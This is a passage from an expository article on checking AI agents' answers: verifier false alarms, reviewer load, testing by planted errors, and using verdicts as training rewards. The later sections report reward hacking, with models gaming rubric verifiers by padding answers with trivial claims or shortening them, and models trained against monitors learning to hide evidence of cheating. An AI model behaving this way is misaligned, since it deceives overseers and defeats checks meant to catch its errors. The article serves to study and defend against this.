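| Send it to a person | Ask a reviewer to compare the total with the rows | The reviewer loses time and the user waits |

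Blocking makes most sense before an irreversible action. If the email to Dana had gone out with the wrong total, blocking the final answer would have been too late, so the check would have had to run before the email call.

Returning the answer to the agent for revision doesn't require a person, but the agent can make a correct answer worse. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) measured this on difficult questions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RARR, which revises answers using retrieved evidence, corrected 47.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of the right ones. CoVe, in which the model writes and answers its own check questions, corrected 40.8% and spoiled 7.5%.

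If RARR's rates applied to the 1,000 answers above, the results would be:

| Answers sent for correction | Errors fixed | Sound answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 14 | 44 |
| The 48 flagged with SAURON's rates | 14 | 1 |
| The 398 flagged with Epistemic Guard's rates | 14 | 17 |

Correcting every answer would do more harm than good unless at least 9% of them were faulty.

The harm may be greater when a verifier flags a correct claim to the agent as an error. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 rewrote the flagged claims up to three times, until the verifier stopped flagging them. The 606 flags concerned 160 distinct claims. The rewriting corrected 38 of the 59 claims that were real errors. It also turned 15 of the 75 claims flagged by mistake into errors and made another 17 weaker or vaguer. The final answers contained 49 real errors that the verifier flagged, and 17 of these (35%)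 came from the rewriting.

A rewrite can also fail outright. In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026), the corrector turned the citations in a sound answer into an endless repetition of article numbers. This happened only once in 231 questions, but it is a reason to keep the original answer and compare it with the revision.

Correction works best when the feedback is exact. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove that two programs were equivalent, and software checked each step. With the checker's feedback, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%, though some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since the models had only one attempt without feedback. For the refund answer, "the 20 rows sum to $3,140" is more useful to the agent than "this answer may contain a hallucination", which doesn't identify the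 error.

Supervising an agent during its run takes more model calls than checking its final answer. Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run to supervise an agent that took 11 steps. Its checks on the final answer added at most one call.

### Reviewers, false alarms and "verified" labels

If each review takes five minutes, the 48 flags in the first column of the opening table take four hours and the 398 in the second take 33 hours. Pogorelec reports that engineers call the time they spend double-checking agents the "verification tax".

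Frequent false alarms may also make reviewers careless, or lead them to turn the verifier off. It is unclear how many false alarms this takes. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011), a study of software that alerted soldiers to problems, had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would make users shut the software off. The study's experts judged that fewer than 10% of its alerts had too little value, and they considered that rate acceptable. For comparison, the study cites a pediatric intensive care unit where 86% of alarms were false. With Epistemic Guard's rates, 93% of the flags would be false if 3% of answers were faulty.

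An operator can reduce the load on reviewers by sending them only the claims most likely to be wrong. Agreement between checks helps identify these claims. Masimov and colleagues ran their verifier with four ways of searching the guidelines. Of the distinct claims flagged under all four, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one.

Disagreement between models can also reveal errors that a verifier has accepted. A second model, GPT-5.4, reviewed 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. A physician who did not know the models' verdicts found 3 of those 11 to be wrong, compared with 2 of 89 taken at random from the rest. These numbers are small, but the gap suggests that checking disputed claims is a good use of a reviewer's time.

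There is little evidence on how reviewers respond to "verified" labels, but the obvious risk is that they stop checking for themselves. One participant in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues stopped after a single successful check, and a label might have the same effect across a whole page of claims. The word "verified" also omits what the verifier checked. In the refund run, a corrected total of $3,140 would match the rows the query returned, but those rows covered only 20 of October's 31 refunds. "Matches the 20 rows returned" is a safer label because it prompts the reader to ask whether there were more.

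### Testing a workflow

Published rates may not carry over to another product, so operators need to measure their own. They can do this by planting errors in some copies of sound runs. For example, the answer in one copy of a corrected refund run gives the total as $3,140, and the answer in the other gives it as $3,410. The share of altered copies that the verifier flags is its detection rate, and the share of unaltered copies that it flags is its false alarm rate. Operators need both rates, because a verifier can lower its false alarm rate just by flagging less. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) therefore tested monitors on equal numbers of cases that did and did not warrant a notice to the user.

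The sound copies should include honest reports of failure, such as "I tried to email Dana, but it failed", because Epistemic Guard often flagged these. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found a similar problem in a small model used to detect agents cheating on their tasks. The model flagged 48% of the runs in which the agent honestly failed and 35% of those in which the agent honestly succeeded.

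Planted errors cannot show how common real ones are. For that, the operator needs people to label a sample of real runs, including some that the verifier did not flag. The physician's review in the cardiology study shows how to estimate the missed errors. She or he checked all 11 disputed claims but only 89 of the other 289, so each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

(11/300 × 3/11) + (289/300 × 2/89) = 3.2%

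The raw count of 5 errors in 100 claims would have given a rate of 5%. The lower estimate implies about 450 errors among all 14,274 accepted claims, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. The verifier may therefore have missed more errors than the 284 it caught. Masimov and colleagues report real errors in only 1.7% of final answers, a figure that excludes every error the verifier accepted.

A small sample can miss rare errors. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 100 unflagged answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

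The operator should repeat the tests whenever the model, a tool, the prompt or the verifier changes. *CURA* (2026), which describes alarms for agents that operate a computer, found that a fixed threshold produced three times as many false alarms under new conditions. Results can also differ between tasks, and an average over all tasks would hide the differences. At one threshold, the alarms caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, 22% in browser tasks and none in some others.

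Running the verifier several times on the same stored answer also helps, because its verdict may change. Of the real errors caught in the cardiology study, only about 12% were flagged in all three runs. That figure doesn't measure how often the verdict changes, because each run began with a newly written answer, which may not have contained the same error.

### When a verdict becomes a training reward

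Developers can also use a verifier to train the agent. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If the verifier supplies the scores, the model may learn to report its evidence accurately, but it may also learn to score well without doing so, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a verifier that accepted "I have emailed the summary to Dana" without checking the tool call would reward the claim even when it was false.

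In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how this develops. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using a verifier to score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. At regular intervals, three stronger models from different developers reviewed the criteria that the verifier had newly credited the model with meeting. The table shows how much of this new credit all three rejected.

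| Verifier used for training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising and did not reveal that the model trained with it was getting worse. On a separate medical benchmark, that model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied the required content, or addressed a related topic instead.

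Quality declined even with the better verifier. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more incorrect claims. The exact figures are uncertain because the comparison relies on model judges and a single training run for each setting.

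Penalizing unsupported claims is an obvious remedy, but models can get around that too.

| Reward | How a model can exploit it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A low share of unsupported claims | Add correct but trivial claims | Make the penalty depend on how well the answer does the task |
| A high share of correct claims | Write short answers with little detail | Reward detail and relevance as well |
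| A total over many criteria | Meet the easy ones and miss a critical one | Give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them |

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes how adding trivial claims can lower a model's measured error rate. An answer with 2 unsupported claims out of 10 has an error rate of 20%, and adding 10 trivial, supported claims lowers it to 10% even though both unsupported claims remain. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that its model shortened its answers, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) discusses the trade-off between easy and critical criteria. Refusals are another risk because AgentLTL's grounding rule passes them automatically.

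#### The case for and against

The main argument for training is that detection alone does not make the agent more reliable. Each flag takes effort to handle, and an agent that confabulates less triggers fewer flags. The reward can also be simple. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives credit to an answer only if a verifier finds no contradiction with retrieved documents, so extra correct claims cannot make up for a false one.

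Training can also target errors that people tend to miss. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, collected 2,728 examples of answers about images and measured how well people recognized the errors. They then trained a model with heavier penalties for mistakes on questions where people were bad at recognizing errors. On questions with hard-to-spot errors, the model's accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points higher than after training that rewarded accuracy alone.

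The main argument against using the verifier in training is that doing so can ruin it as a detector. If a model learns which errors the verifier misses, the number of flags falls while those errors remain. Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models trained against monitors of their written reasoning can learn to hide evidence of reward hacking. *CURA* advises developers never to train an agent against its own monitor. SAURON's developers have not tested it as a training reward or against agents trained to deceive it, so its low error rates are not evidence that it would stay accurate in either case.

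The objection to training on verdicts is weaker for claims that code can check against tool results, such as a total or the status of an email, because persuasive wording cannot change the record. It is strongest for penalties on what a model writes in its reasoning, since the model can avoid them by writing less. A developer who trains on verdicts should keep a different verifier and a sample of human-labeled runs out of the training.

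That second verifier can show when reward hacking begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. To counter this, the paper leaves out some of the criteria at random during training, while *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria beforehand. Developers can also practise detecting reward hacking by planting known biases in a judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to see when a model began to exploit the biases and to test whether an automated monitor could find that point in the training logs.
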